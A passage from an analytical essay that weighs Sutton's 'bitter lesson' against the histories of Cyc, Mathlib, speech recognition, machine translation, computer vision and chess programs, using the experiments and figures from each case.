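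Cycorp published no results on the public tests that other AI researchers used, so we can't tell whether Cyc's abilities levelled off as assertions accumulated, which is what the plateau claim predicts. Cyc's record supports only the claim that its amount of knowledge grew linearly.

### The prediction that learning would take off

Lenat never planned to enter everything by hand. His earlier program AM started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb, arrived at ideas such as prime numbers, and then stopped finding anything interesting. Its successor, Eurisko, eventually stopped making discoveries too. Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed how little knowledge both programs had started with, and compared the programs to a campfire too small and too far from the trees to start a forest fire.

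They drew a graph of how fast a program could gain knowledge, depending on how much it already had. The rate of hand-coding was "fairly constant". It might fall a little, because related entries would take longer to find, or rise a little, because people could copy and edit existing ones. The rate of learning by discovery kept rising. The graph thus shows the popular contrast between linear growth from hand-writing and compounding growth from learning. But in their plan, people had to enter the initial knowledge by hand, because a program with little knowledge would learn too slowly.

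The idea can be put in a simple equation. Let K be the number of items a program has, H the number that people add each year, and r the number that the program learns each year per item it already has. Growth is then

H + r·K

items a year. While K is much smaller than H/r, growth is nearly linear; when K is much larger, growth is nearly exponential. If people add 100,000 items a year and r is 0.1, the program learns as much as people add once it has a million items. If r is 0.001, that takes 100 million. Nobody knew r, so a long period of linear growth could not by itself refute the prediction.

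They did estimate that a million entries or fewer would bring a significant improvement, and that this would take about 200 person-years of labour, $50 million and ten years. After that, the program would learn by reading, and later by making discoveries of its own. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) reported half a million entries and predicted a tenfold increase by mid-1990 and another by the end of 1994, which would have made 50 million. He expected Cyc to begin learning mostly on its own at about that point, and jokingly gave the date as 1 September 1994. He also reported that new facts were taking less and less work to enter.

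In 1995 Cyc had a million assertions. Even its final total of 30 million was below the target for 1994, although the comparison is rough because Cyc underwent a major rewrite around 1990 and the definition of an entry changed. Lenat kept postponing the take-off. In 2001 he expected 100 million assertions by 2007, and in 2016 he described Cyc as essentially done, though it had not begun to learn on its own. A take-off would also have sharply raised output per person-year, but this rose only by about half while the number of assertions grew thirtyfold.

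Language models eventually learned from reading on a huge scale, and they began without any hand-written store of common sense. That counts against the central assumption of Cyc's plan, that learning could not start until people had entered a great deal of knowledge by hand.

Some of Cyc's defenders reply that the threshold was real but higher than Lenat thought. The equation allows this, but without a new estimate of r, no evidence could count against the prediction. Another reply is that Cyc was underfunded, since the leading AI companies now spend far more than $200 million a year. But Lenat and Feigenbaum had asked for a quarter of that sum. Lenat (2019), in *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, argued that logic and statistical learning have different strengths and can work together. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* makes a similar case, and gives the example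 that people who have learned the rules of arithmetic outperform chatbots that learned from examples. Newer models are much better at arithmetic, so the example is now weaker. A partnership between logic and learning is plausible, but this is a much weaker claim than the 1987 one because it doesn't include a take-off.

### Mathlib and reuse

Mathlib is the strongest counterexample to the idea that hand-written knowledge must stall. It is the shared library of Lean, a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reports that it grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines in the two years after it began in 2017, with 73 contributors. It had reached 1.9 million lines by the time of *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) and 2.36 million by *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026). The Lean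 community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 588 contributors. Other hand-built libraries are larger, such as the Archive of Formal Proofs, with 4.8 million lines.

These figures come from different ways of counting lines, but they imply an average of about 300,000 new lines a year from 2019 to 2025 and somewhat more since then. After a very fast start, mathlib's text has grown roughly linearly, even with many more contributors. Any compounding would be in how much each new line can do.

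A theorem makes later ones easier to prove because people can cite it instead of proving it again. For example, one theorem says that a group, a basic structure in algebra, has only one identity element. Once that is proved, anyone who registers a new structure as a group can use it, and every other general theorem about groups, without further work. Contributors can also mark a theorem as a simplification rule, which Lean's simplifier tries automatically in later proofs, so hand-written knowledge makes an automatic method stronger.

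Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, studied how much this kind of reuse can gain. For example, with a symbol only for one, writing 999,999 takes 999,999 symbols. Adding names for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 cuts this to 54, nine of each kind. Each further name extends the range of numbers that can be written briefly tenfold. This works because the order of the symbols does not matter. For strings in which order matters and there are no other regularities, the researchers proved that even a much larger stock of names extends the range only by a constant factor. Whether reuse brings exponential or linear gains therefore depends on the regularities in the domain.

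Mathlib resembles the numerals. The researchers counted the symbols in each entry twice, first as written and then with every reference replaced by its full content. The written length was about the same at every depth in the library, while the expanded length roughly doubled with each level. The longest entry expanded to about 10^104 symbols. Nobody would have written the expanded version, so its length doesn't measure how much work mathlib has saved people. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Network Structure of Mathlib* that Lean inserts 74 percent of the links between entries automatically, so some of the depth may come from how Lean works rather than from mathematics.

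Mathlib differs from XCON and Cyc in several ways that help explain why reuse worked. A theorem includes all its conditions, and Lean has checked that the conclusion follows from them, so nobody will later find an exception, as penguins are to the rule that birds fly. A theorem also remains true, while half of XCON's product knowledge could go out of date in a year. Most users depend only on a theorem's statement, not its proof. Asher and Pellegrino point out that, outside a few files, Mathlib relies on the general properties of the real numbers rather than on how it constructs them, so contributors could replace the construction without rewriting the rest.

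This separation limits the interactions that make upkeep harder, but it takes continual work. Mathlib used to have separate definitions for many combinations of algebra and ordering, such as ordered groups and linearly ordered groups. Each new algebraic or order structure multiplied the possible combinations. A contributor split the definitions into independent parts that can be combined as needed. Baanen and colleagues report that this cut the time Lean spent searching for such structures by 20 percent. When Lean 4 replaced Lean 3, the community spent ten months converting about a million lines with an automatic translator's help. The conversion left more than 5,000 notes about unresolved problems, of which about 1,500 remained in 2025. About 1,500 proposed changes were also open, and about 30 maintainers had the final say on them. The library still needs upkeep, but it has kept growing.

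A proof checker does not guarantee that a library's entries will be reused. Asher and Pellegrino compared mathlib with Atlas, a library that AI systems wrote with little human review. In Atlas, 61 percent of the text is in entries that the rest of the library uses exactly once, compared with 31 percent in mathlib. Atlas is younger and may serve a different purpose, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human or AI authorship. Still, the difference suggests that mathlib's design and years of revision contribute to reuse, as well as its subject.

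### A comparison with everything else held fixed

None of these histories has a comparison group. Nobody gave a second team Cyc's budget to spend on learning, and no other common-sense project had steady funding for four decades. Cyc's failure could therefore be due to the idea of writing knowledge by hand, to Lenat's decisions, or to both. Comparing Cyc with mathlib does not settle this, because the projects differ in too many ways. One company controlled Cyc, while hundreds of volunteers built mathlib, and the two differ in subject and in how people check the entries.

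*ProofEvolve* (2026) ran a controlled test of accumulation by giving an automatic prover a series of artificial problems in which later theorems build on earlier ones. The prover solved 19.8 percent of the problems when it could keep the results it had proved, and 7.3 percent when the researchers emptied its library before each problem. Reuse was bound to help, because the researchers had designed the problems for it. On competition-style problems, a library of 1,000 earlier proofs raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points, and by 5.3 points in another setting. The prover had written all of those proofs itself, so accumulated knowledge can help even when no person wrote it.

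## Speech, language and vision: how learned systems replaced designed ones

Speech recognition, the third of Sutton's four cases, offers a more direct comparison than Cyc or mathlib. In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), began a five-year project in which several teams worked towards the same target. According to Sutton, newer statistical methods that did much more computation beat methods that relied on human knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the vocal tract.

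### The speech competition of 1971 to 1976

The target was a system that could understand connected sentences from many cooperative speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar. It had to get the meaning right in more than 90 percent of sentences, using about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy called this highly ambitious because almost nobody had experience with connected speech. He led the work at Carnegie Mellon University, which entered two systems, Harpy and Hearsay-II. The research company BBN entered HWIM, and the System Development Corporation (SDC) entered a fourth system. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues reproduce the final 1976 results in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*.

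| System | Speakers tested | Words that could come next, on average | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 1 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the target. The HWIM and SDC results are hard to compare with Harpy's because those teams had chosen tasks in which many more words could come next at each point in a sentence. Harpy and Hearsay-II were run on the same task and test data, but Hearsay-II's test had only 22 sentences, so an error rate of 9 percent means two mistakes.

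People gave Harpy a grammar, a graph of each word's possible pronunciations, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. A program combined these into one network before anyone spoke. Erman and colleagues illustrate the method with a grammar that allows only six sentences, such as "please help us" and "please show me everything". The program first built a network of words, in which "please" leads to "help" or "show". It then replaced each word with its pronunciation graph and applied the rules for word boundaries. Every path through the finished network was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. The network for the full task had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile.

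To recognize a sentence, Harpy divided the sound into short segments and worked through them from left to right. At each segment it extended every remaining path, scored how well the next node matched the sound, and dropped the paths whose scores fell too far behind the best one. Researchers call this beam search. Harpy usually had to score only about 3 percent of the nodes. When several paths scored about equally, it kept them all, so it seldom discarded the right one.

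Hearsay-II used much of the same knowledge but kept it in separate programs, which communicated by posting guesses in a shared store called the blackboard. One program might propose a syllable, another might combine syllables into a word, and a third might predict which words could come next. A scheduler chose the most promising guess to work on. This design was flexible but slow, so Hearsay-II could follow fewer alternatives. Erman and colleagues thought Harpy was more accurate for three reasons: it searched more widely, it had better rules for word boundaries, and its team had tuned it more, partly because each test run took little computing time.

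The result supports Sutton on search, since a simple search through many candidates beat an elaborate scheme for choosing among a few. The rest of his account does not fit, because people had written the knowledge in Harpy's network by hand, and Harpy used the least computation of the four systems. Reddy called the project one of the few examples in AI in which adding knowledge made a program both faster and more accurate.

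An earlier comparison at Carnegie Mellon fits Sutton's description better. In 1974 James Baker demonstrated Dragon, the first system for connected speech to use a Markov model, which assigns a probability to each step from one state to the next. Dragon searched every path in its network. Over a range of tasks it got 51 percent of sentences wrong, compared with 69 percent for Hearsay-I, a knowledge-based predecessor of Hearsay-II, but it ran five to ten times slower. Bruce Lowerre then studied which design choices in the two systems mattered and used the results to build Harpy. He explains in his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, that he kept Dragon's idea of a single network but left out its transition probabilities.

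### Hidden Markov models

Those probabilities later became the basis of the field. A hidden Markov model treats a spoken word as a chain of states, such as its successive sounds. At each moment the model either stays in its current state, which makes the sound longer, or moves to the next, and each choice has a probability. Each state also has a probability of producing any given acoustic measurement. The states are "hidden" because the recognizer receives only the measurements and must infer the states from them.

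The recognizer looks for the words that are most probable given the sound:

P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) · P(words)

Suppose someone says "tell Bob" with an unclear vowel. The vowel has a probability of 0.3 under the model for "tell" and 0.4 under the model for "till", and everything else matches equally well. From the sound alone, "till" is the better guess. But if "tell Bob" is 50 times as common as "till Bob" in ordinary text, the comparison becomes 0.3 × 50 against 0.4 × 1, which makes "tell" about 37 times as likely as "till".

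A training program estimates the acoustic probabilities from recordings and their transcripts, without anyone having to mark where each sound begins. The program starts with rough values, uses them to estimate which state produced each moment of each recording, recalculates the values from those estimates, and repeats. More recordings therefore improve the model without further work from a linguist. Harpy adjusted its sound templates to each speaker, but its pronunciation graphs improved only when a person edited them.

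Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM developed this approach outside the ARPA project and published its best-known account in 1983. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* says that DARPA resumed funding the field in the mid-1980s, this time around shared evaluations. Teams now tested their systems on the same recordings, so their results were much easier to compare than those of 1976. The same chronology quotes Jelinek's colleague Robert Mercer as saying in 1985, "There is no data like more data". An even better-known line from IBM was the joke that the speech recognizer improved every time the group fired a linguist.

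Rogers (2026) repeats the joke in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* and separates two readings of Sutton. The hard reading is the slogan that scale is all you need, and the soft one is only that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost. The speech systems of the 1980s fit only the soft reading. Sphinx, which Kai-Fu Lee and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s, used hidden Markov models and could recognize speakers it had never heard before. Lee's team said they achieved this by adding knowledge to the models in several ways, such as making separate models for the sounds in short, common words, which people tend to pronounce carelessly. On a DARPA task with 997 words, Sphinx got 71 percent of words right when any word could follow any other, and 96 percent when a grammar narrowed the choice to the equivalent of about 20 words.

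Sutton's few sentences on speech therefore compress about two decades. Harpy, a system full of hand-written knowledge, won the competition of the 1970s, and statistical models took over in the 1980s. This order fits his claim that knowledge helps early, but it is weaker evidence that knowledge then plateaus, because nobody kept adding to Harpy for long enough to find out. Its designers did foresee that its network would be hard to extend to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, and that it needed a lot of memory. Erman and colleagues thought that cheaper memory might solve this, but they expected harder tasks to favour designs like Hearsay-II, which could combine more varied kinds of knowledge. Instead, over forty years, researchers removed human knowledge from speech recognition piece by piece. Hand-made pronunciation dictionaries and phoneme models remained standard until deep learning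 began to replace them in the 2010s.

### More text in place of better rules

Sutton says that the success of statistical methods in speech recognition gradually changed all of language processing. Research at Microsoft and Google shows how much additional data helped during this change.

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, wanted to improve a grammar checker. They first tried giving existing learning methods more text, rather than designing better methods or features. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Edited text already contains the right word, so no one had to label the data by hand. Banko and Brill trained four learning methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times as many as anyone had used for this problem before. Each method's average accuracy rose roughly linearly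 with the logarithm of the amount of text.

Accuracy on "among" and "between" rose from 81.8 percent with a million words to 90.2 percent with a billion. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so each doubling added an average of 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 to 98.8 percent, or 0.3 points per doubling. But each doubling removed a larger share of the remaining errors for the second pair, about 11 percent compared with 6 percent for the first. By either measure, each extra word helped less than the one before, but none of the four methods was close to its limit at the million words that researchers normally used.

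Combining methods by vote, a common refinement, also stopped helping as the training text grew. When three of the methods voted on each answer, they beat the best single method if the training text was very small. Beyond a million words voting gained little, and with the most text it made the results worse. Researchers who had tested only on small collections would have overrated voting.

Banko and Brill then tried adding training text without supplying the correct answers. They trained ten versions of one method on a million words, had them label new text, and kept the cases where all ten agreed. Accuracy on "among" and "between" rose to 83.4 percent, then fell as they added more of this text. The earlier steady gains had depended on correct labels, which came from the people who had written and edited the text. A reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*,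 reported that even a billion words were not enough to produce stable frequency estimates for some words.

The experiment shows that collecting more text could be more worthwhile than developing a better learning method. It does not compare rules with learning, because it did not include a hand-written grammar checker.

Translation came closer to a contest between learned systems and linguistic knowledge. In 2005 Franz Och of Google showed translation researchers a chart of his system's accuracy as its training text grew to over a trillion words. The text trained a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is and so helps the system choose the most fluent translation. Accuracy was scored with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with human translations. Each doubling of the text raised the score by about the same amount. Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues,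 one of whom was there, describe the audience's shock in *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023).

The language model simply counted how often short sequences of words occurred. Many reasonable sequences never occur even in a huge collection of text, so researchers had developed sophisticated formulas to estimate their probability. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) introduced a crude method called Stupid Backoff. If a sequence had never occurred, the program used the count for a shorter one and applied a fixed penalty. This took little enough computation to use on two trillion words, and its quality approached that of a leading formula as the amount of text grew.

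Academic researchers, who had less data than Google, often improved their translation systems by adding information about grammar. According to Saphra and colleagues, Google tested the promising ideas at full scale, but its statistical translator remained a table of phrases to the end, and the work on syntax and semantics produced no lasting inventions. This is good evidence that the gains from linguistic knowledge did not hold at larger scale. Without figures from Google's tests, though, we can't tell whether those gains shrank as the data grew or were unreliable from the start.

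Google's advantage did not last either. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware convincingly won an annual contest for translation into English. It used KenLM, a program that built large language models far more efficiently. KenLM could build a model from 126 billion words and other tokens on one machine in under three days. The ideas behind it concerned memory and sorting and drew on no knowledge of English. Soon afterwards neural networks replaced the whole statistical approach. Saphra and colleagues point out that neither approach was useful for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, because there was too little text to learn from.

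### From SIFT to AlexNet

Sutton says that computer vision researchers once thought in terms of edges, simple solid shapes or "SIFT features", and have now discarded all of these. David Lowe introduced SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, in 1999 to describe small parts of an image so that a program can recognize them again. It blurs the image by different amounts and looks for spots that stand out. It finds the main direction in which brightness changes around each spot and measures everything else relative to that direction, so rotating the image makes little difference. It then divides the area around the spot into a four-by-four grid and records how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions in each cell, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers for each spot.

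To label photographs, researchers typically grouped similar lists, summarized which groups occurred in a picture, and trained a program to predict the label from that summary. These systems already learned from data, but they learned only how to predict labels from features that people had designed.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, a network that learned the features too. In 2012 they entered it in the annual ImageNet competition, which provided 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and was marked wrong only if all five were incorrect. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry, which used designed features.

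Both entrants had the same labelled photographs available, which makes this a better comparison than most in the history of AI, but it still does not isolate the effect of compute. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) attributes the breakthrough to the combination of a huge labelled dataset, better network designs, fast graphics processors and earlier foundational research. Sutton's "discarded" is also too strong, because programs that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from photographs still commonly use SIFT to match points between the images.

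AlexNet had its own built-in structure, convolution, which reduced the number of weights it had to learn. Its first layer applies 96 filters at each of 55 × 55 positions, and each filter covers a patch of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. Because every position shares the same filters, the layer needs only 34,848 weights. With separate filters for each position, it would need 105 million. If each unit also drew on the entire image instead of one patch, it would need 44 billion, far more than 1.2 million training photographs could plausibly determine.

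### Counting the human work

In his 2019 reply to Sutton, Brooks first argued that people designed convolutional networks around the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and that making a network learn this would take "many orders of magnitude" more computation. He also argued that deep learning had moved human effort elsewhere, since engineers now designed a network and a training procedure for each problem and other people labelled the data. He gave the example of a network that read a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's colour under different lighting. A network could be taught this with more labelled pictures, but Brooks considered that as much a way of building in knowledge as programming it directly. He concluded that a fair comparison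 must count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity, electricity and hardware.

Brooks is right about what to count, but he did not count it. Labelling often takes little time. At ten seconds per photograph, one person could label the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in about 3,300 hours, less than two years of full-time work. Checking each label several times would multiply that figure, but the total would still be far below the 2,000 person-years that went into Cyc. Labelling also needs no theory of vision, and thousands of research groups have reused the same labels. Ngai and Yarowsky's experiment is closer to the accounting that Brooks asked for, since it directly compared time spent labelling with time spent writing rules, and labelling produced better results. Moving human work from rules to labels can therefore reduce the total, even if some human work remains.

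His argument about network design is harder to answer with arithmetic, because nobody has recorded how many hours researchers spent on designs that failed. The evidence comes instead from the results researchers got when they removed most of the design.

### Vision without convolution

In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the Vision Transformer. It cuts a picture into squares, typically of 16 × 16 pixels, and converts each into a list of numbers. In every later layer, the network can update each square's numbers using information from any other square. It has to learn which squares are neighbours and whether that matters. The design still includes the assumptions that the pixels within a square belong together and that the network should process every square in the same way.

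Results depended on the amount of data. Trained on the 1.3 million images of the standard ImageNet set, Vision Transformers did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million images the two were about even, and with 300 million the Vision Transformers were ahead. The best one then reached 88.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.5 percent for a leading convolutional network, and took about a quarter as much computation to train. This contradicts Brooks's prediction about computing costs. Without convolution, however, the network needed well over a hundred times as many images as the standard set before it had a clear lead.

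Later work made it less clear that this result was an example of the bitter lesson, with built-in structure helping at first and then holding a method back. In 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues, mostly at Facebook's AI laboratory, gradually updated a standard convolutional network from 2015. Modern training methods alone raised its accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 percent. After they also changed many details of the design, their networks matched or slightly beat comparable Transformers. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, with a wide range of computing budgets. Their networks matched the reported results of Vision Transformers with similar budgets, and the best reached 90.4 percent accuracy.

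Part of the apparent advantage of Transformers had therefore come from how people trained and tuned the networks. The performance gap between the two kinds of network seems to close as data grows, and there is no good evidence that convolution limits the performance a network can eventually reach. Convolution helps a network learn from scarce data and does little harm when data is plentiful, as one would expect if its assumption is close to true. Sutton's third claim, that built-in knowledge later hinders progress, holds for SIFT in image labelling but not for convolution.

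### Where "end to end" begins

In his September 2025 essay on robots, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks concedes more to Sutton than he had in 2019. He says that leaving as much as possible to learning was critical to the success of speech recognition and image labelling. Speech researchers had to give up explicit models of phonemes, and vision researchers had to give up models of lines, shapes, shading and colour constancy (the ability to judge an object's colour in different light). In 2019, his main example of what was wrong with the networks had been their lack of colour constancy.

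But he argues that people still decide what the learning system receives as input, and that this was essential in speech, vision and language models. In speech, his most detailed example, learning starts only after several processing steps. A typical system measures the sound wave 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that help to distinguish consonants, and cuts the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds. It then calculates each frame's energy in different frequency bands, often spaced to match human hearing. Engineers developed much of this processing for telephone networks, where they needed to know how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it.

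This shows that the successful systems used human knowledge, but not that they needed it. One way to find out is to remove the engineered processing, as researchers at Facebook did in 2020 with wav2vec 2.0, a speech system that learns its first layers from the raw sound wave. It worked very well. OpenAI's Whisper, released two years later and trained on 680,000 hours of recordings, kept the frequency bands. Engineered input in speech thus seems to be a convenience rather than the cause of success. Brooks's wider point is about touch in robots, where there is no comparable tradition of recording and compressing the signal. The choice of input could matter much more there, because a system can't learn from information its sensors never captured.

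### Two decades of vision abstracts

Yousefi and Collins tried to measure how far the field of computer vision had moved in Sutton's direction. They randomly sampled about 200 papers a year, from 2005 to 2024, from CVPR, one of the field's main conferences. Three language models scored each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five questions, such as how far the work favored learning over human engineering and how well its method would scale with computation. The average scores for learning and scalability rose over the two decades, most steeply between 2015 and 2020. The score for favoring search over hand-designed strategies did not rise similarly.

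The flat score for search is suspicious because the instructions to the language models listed gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, as an example of search. If the models had applied that definition consistently, the score should have risen as neural networks took over the field. Yousefi and Collins had no human ratings to check the models' scores against. The three models agreed fairly well about learning but hardly at all on whether a paper followed fundamental principles.

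They also tested whether papers closer to the bitter lesson received more citations. The total score explained 17 percent of the variation in citations among papers from 2015, 13 percent in each of the next two years, and almost nothing for papers from 2021. Even a strong relationship would be ambiguous, because researchers cite work on topics that currently interest them. Abstracts reflect what researchers chose to emphasize, which after 2012 was increasingly deep learning. Finding out whether learning and compute caused the progress would require comparing how well the methods worked, and the scores didn't measure that.

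## Experiments in games: search, learning and human knowledge compared

In games, researchers can directly compare how well methods work. They can change only one part of a program, then play the new version against the old until the difference in strength is clear. Researchers have run such experiments for decades in chess and Go, two of Sutton's four cases.

### Looking ahead in chess

When a chess program stops searching, it uses an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number, to estimate who is ahead. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives the usual starting values: about 1 for a pawn, 3 to 3.5 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 8.5 to 10 for a queen. The formula then adds or subtracts a little for features such as exposed kings, weak pawns and pieces with few squares to move to.

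Suppose White is choosing between two moves, A and B, and the program looks two plies ahead. (A ply is one move by one player.) After A, Black has two replies, which lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to White. Black will choose the first, so A is worth 3. After B, the first reply the program examines leads to a position worth 2. The program can now reject B without examining Black's other replies, because B is worth at most 2 and A is worth 3. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the program's choice of move. With 30 to 40 legal moves in a typical position, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 35 without pruning, and pruning can reduce that factor to about 6.

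Deeper search can replace a hand-written rule. A program that looks one ply ahead and counts pieces will take a defended pawn with its queen. A programmer could prevent this by adding a rule about defended pieces or by having the program look two plies ahead, far enough to include the recapture of the queen. *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) explains that, at the extremes, a program would need only perfect knowledge or only exhaustive search, but interesting games lie in between.

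Endgames with few pieces are an exception, because a computer can work out every position. In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories did this for king and queen against king and rook. Chess players had been certain that the defending rook must stay close to its king. Thompson's table showed that the rook could often move away safely and hold out for up to 31 moves. In 1978 he challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win the endgame against the computer within the 50 moves that the rules allow. Browne failed at first, studied the position at length, and then succeeded on the fiftieth move. An evaluation function that rewarded the rook for staying near the king would have made a program defend worse.

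### What an extra ply is worth

Thompson also ran the classic experiment on search. His chess machine, Belle, played twenty-game matches against a copy of itself that differed only in searching one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. These results imply that the deeper version was stronger by about 240 Elo points in the first match and 170 in the second, although with only twenty games per match either figure could easily be off by 100.

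In a larger experiment, Thompson played every search depth from four to nine plies against every other. The fifth ply added 335 points, and the next four added 256, 205, 177 and 120. Monroe Newborn, another chess programmer, had suggested that each doubling of speed was worth 100 points. If each extra ply takes about 5.5 times as much work, that comes to roughly 250 points per ply, which is near the middle of Thompson's range. On that assumption, though, Thompson's gain per doubling fell from about 136 points at the shallow end to 49 at the deep end, whereas under a logarithmic law it would have stayed constant.

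For years it was unclear how general this was. In other experiments with chess programs, the deeper searcher scored about 80 percent at every depth, while in Othello and checkers each extra ply helped less than the last. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) concluded that chess has diminishing returns too. Programs searching up to nine plies made so many mistakes that the next ply always had plenty to correct, which had hidden the effect.

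Later experiments also found diminishing returns from deeper search. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the size of the decline depends on the position and on the quality of the evaluation function. Hobbyist matches on the chess-program site Rebel tested copies of Stockfish 9 (2018) against each other at far greater depths. At around 30 plies, the copy that searched one ply deeper scored only 50 to 55 percent. Each match had 100 games, which is too few to tell whether the gain had disappeared or just become small.

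Part of the decline comes from chess itself. No program can play better than perfectly, and two nearly perfect players usually draw, which keeps the top ratings close together. A plateau in chess strength is therefore weaker evidence against a method than a plateau on a task with room left to improve.

### The price of chess knowledge

In *The Utility of Expert Knowledge*, Schaeffer and Marsland measured the effect of adding rules to a chess program, as Thompson had done for search depth. They divided the hand-written knowledge in their program, Phoenix, into eight routines. They began with a version that had only the tactics routine, played it against versions with one more routine each, kept the best addition, and repeated. Every version searched five plies.

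Adding the full set of knowledge routines raised the program's rating from 1110 to 1786. Each ply of search was worth 250 points, so the routines were worth a little under three plies. Nearly half the gain came from the simplest routine, which scores the space and mobility of the pieces and needs no real chess expertise. Later additions mostly brought smaller gains, and the three routines with the most rules contributed the least. The program often played better without its pawn-structure routine, perhaps because of a bug or because it lacked other knowledge that the routine depended on.

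Schaeffer and Marsland then started from the full program and removed routines. The routine for pawn weaknesses was the most valuable to keep, although mobility had been the most valuable to add first. Some rules therefore helped others, as in the case for reuse, but not enough to stop the overall gains from shrinking. This is direct evidence against linear returns from hand-written knowledge, though it comes from one program and noisy twenty-game matches. The experiment also overstates the value of the knowledge, because every version searched to the same depth, whereas in a real game a slow routine would have left less time for search.

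Knowledge and search also affect each other. In 1990 Hans Berliner and colleagues compared Hitech, a strong chess machine from Carnegie Mellon, with Lotech, a version with most of its chess knowledge removed. The two had very different curves relating strength to speed, and neither curve matched Thompson's for Belle. Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Search Versus Knowledge Revisited Again*, likewise found that the amount of knowledge in a program affects the depth at which its returns start to diminish. A given set of rules is therefore not worth the same number of plies in every program, and a rating curve measured on one program may not predict how much another will gain from faster hardware.

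### Deep Blue

Sutton attributes the defeat of the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 to "massive, deep search". IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him, used 480 specially built chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Hsu (1999) writes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one of his original goals was to find out what would happen if a machine like Belle became a thousand times faster. Belle examined 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, so Deep Blue was about 1,250 times as fast.

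Deep Blue's search speed was about ten doublings above Belle's. At 100 points per doubling, Belle's rating of roughly 2300 should have risen to about 3300, far above any human. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5, which suggests a rating somewhere near 2900. The gain per doubling was therefore closer to 60 points than 100, and even that includes any gain from better knowledge. A six-game match is a poor measurement, and hundreds of chips working together waste some computation, but the estimate fits the bend in Thompson's curve.

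Deep Blue also had much hand-written knowledge. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features, and its designers tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, plus others to cover the known weaknesses of computers. Grandmasters helped prepare its openings. Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996. The team said it had concentrated on improving the machine's knowledge for the rematch, although the machine also became faster.

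This makes Deep Blue poor evidence for search alone. Nobody has published a test of the machine with a simple evaluation function, so we can't tell how much of its strength came from search and how much from knowledge. Deep Blue also complicates Sutton's argument that human knowledge makes a method harder to scale. On an ordinary computer, 8,000 features would have slowed the search badly. The Deep Blue team built them into the circuits, which could compute many of them at once, so the knowledge slowed the search very little.

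Programs for other board games combined search, learning and human knowledge differently. In 1992 the checkers program Chinook lost a match to the world champion Marion Tinsley by 4 wins to 2. Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993), in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, took this as a sign that the brute-force methods of the time would not be enough to beat human champions. In 2007 Schaeffer's team used a huge search to prove that checkers is a draw with perfect play. In Othello, Logistello, which used learning as well as search, beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory. Buro explains in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* that the program formed its own combinations of simple yes-or-no facts about the board and fitted their weights to data, which spared him much of the work of choosing the combinations himself.

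### Stockfish changes its evaluation

Chess programs took longer to make that change. Stockfish, the strongest free chess program, had a hand-written evaluation function that volunteers had improved for years, testing each change over thousands of games. In August 2020 they added a small neural network called NNUE as an alternative. The search stayed much the same, so the two evaluation methods could be compared directly.

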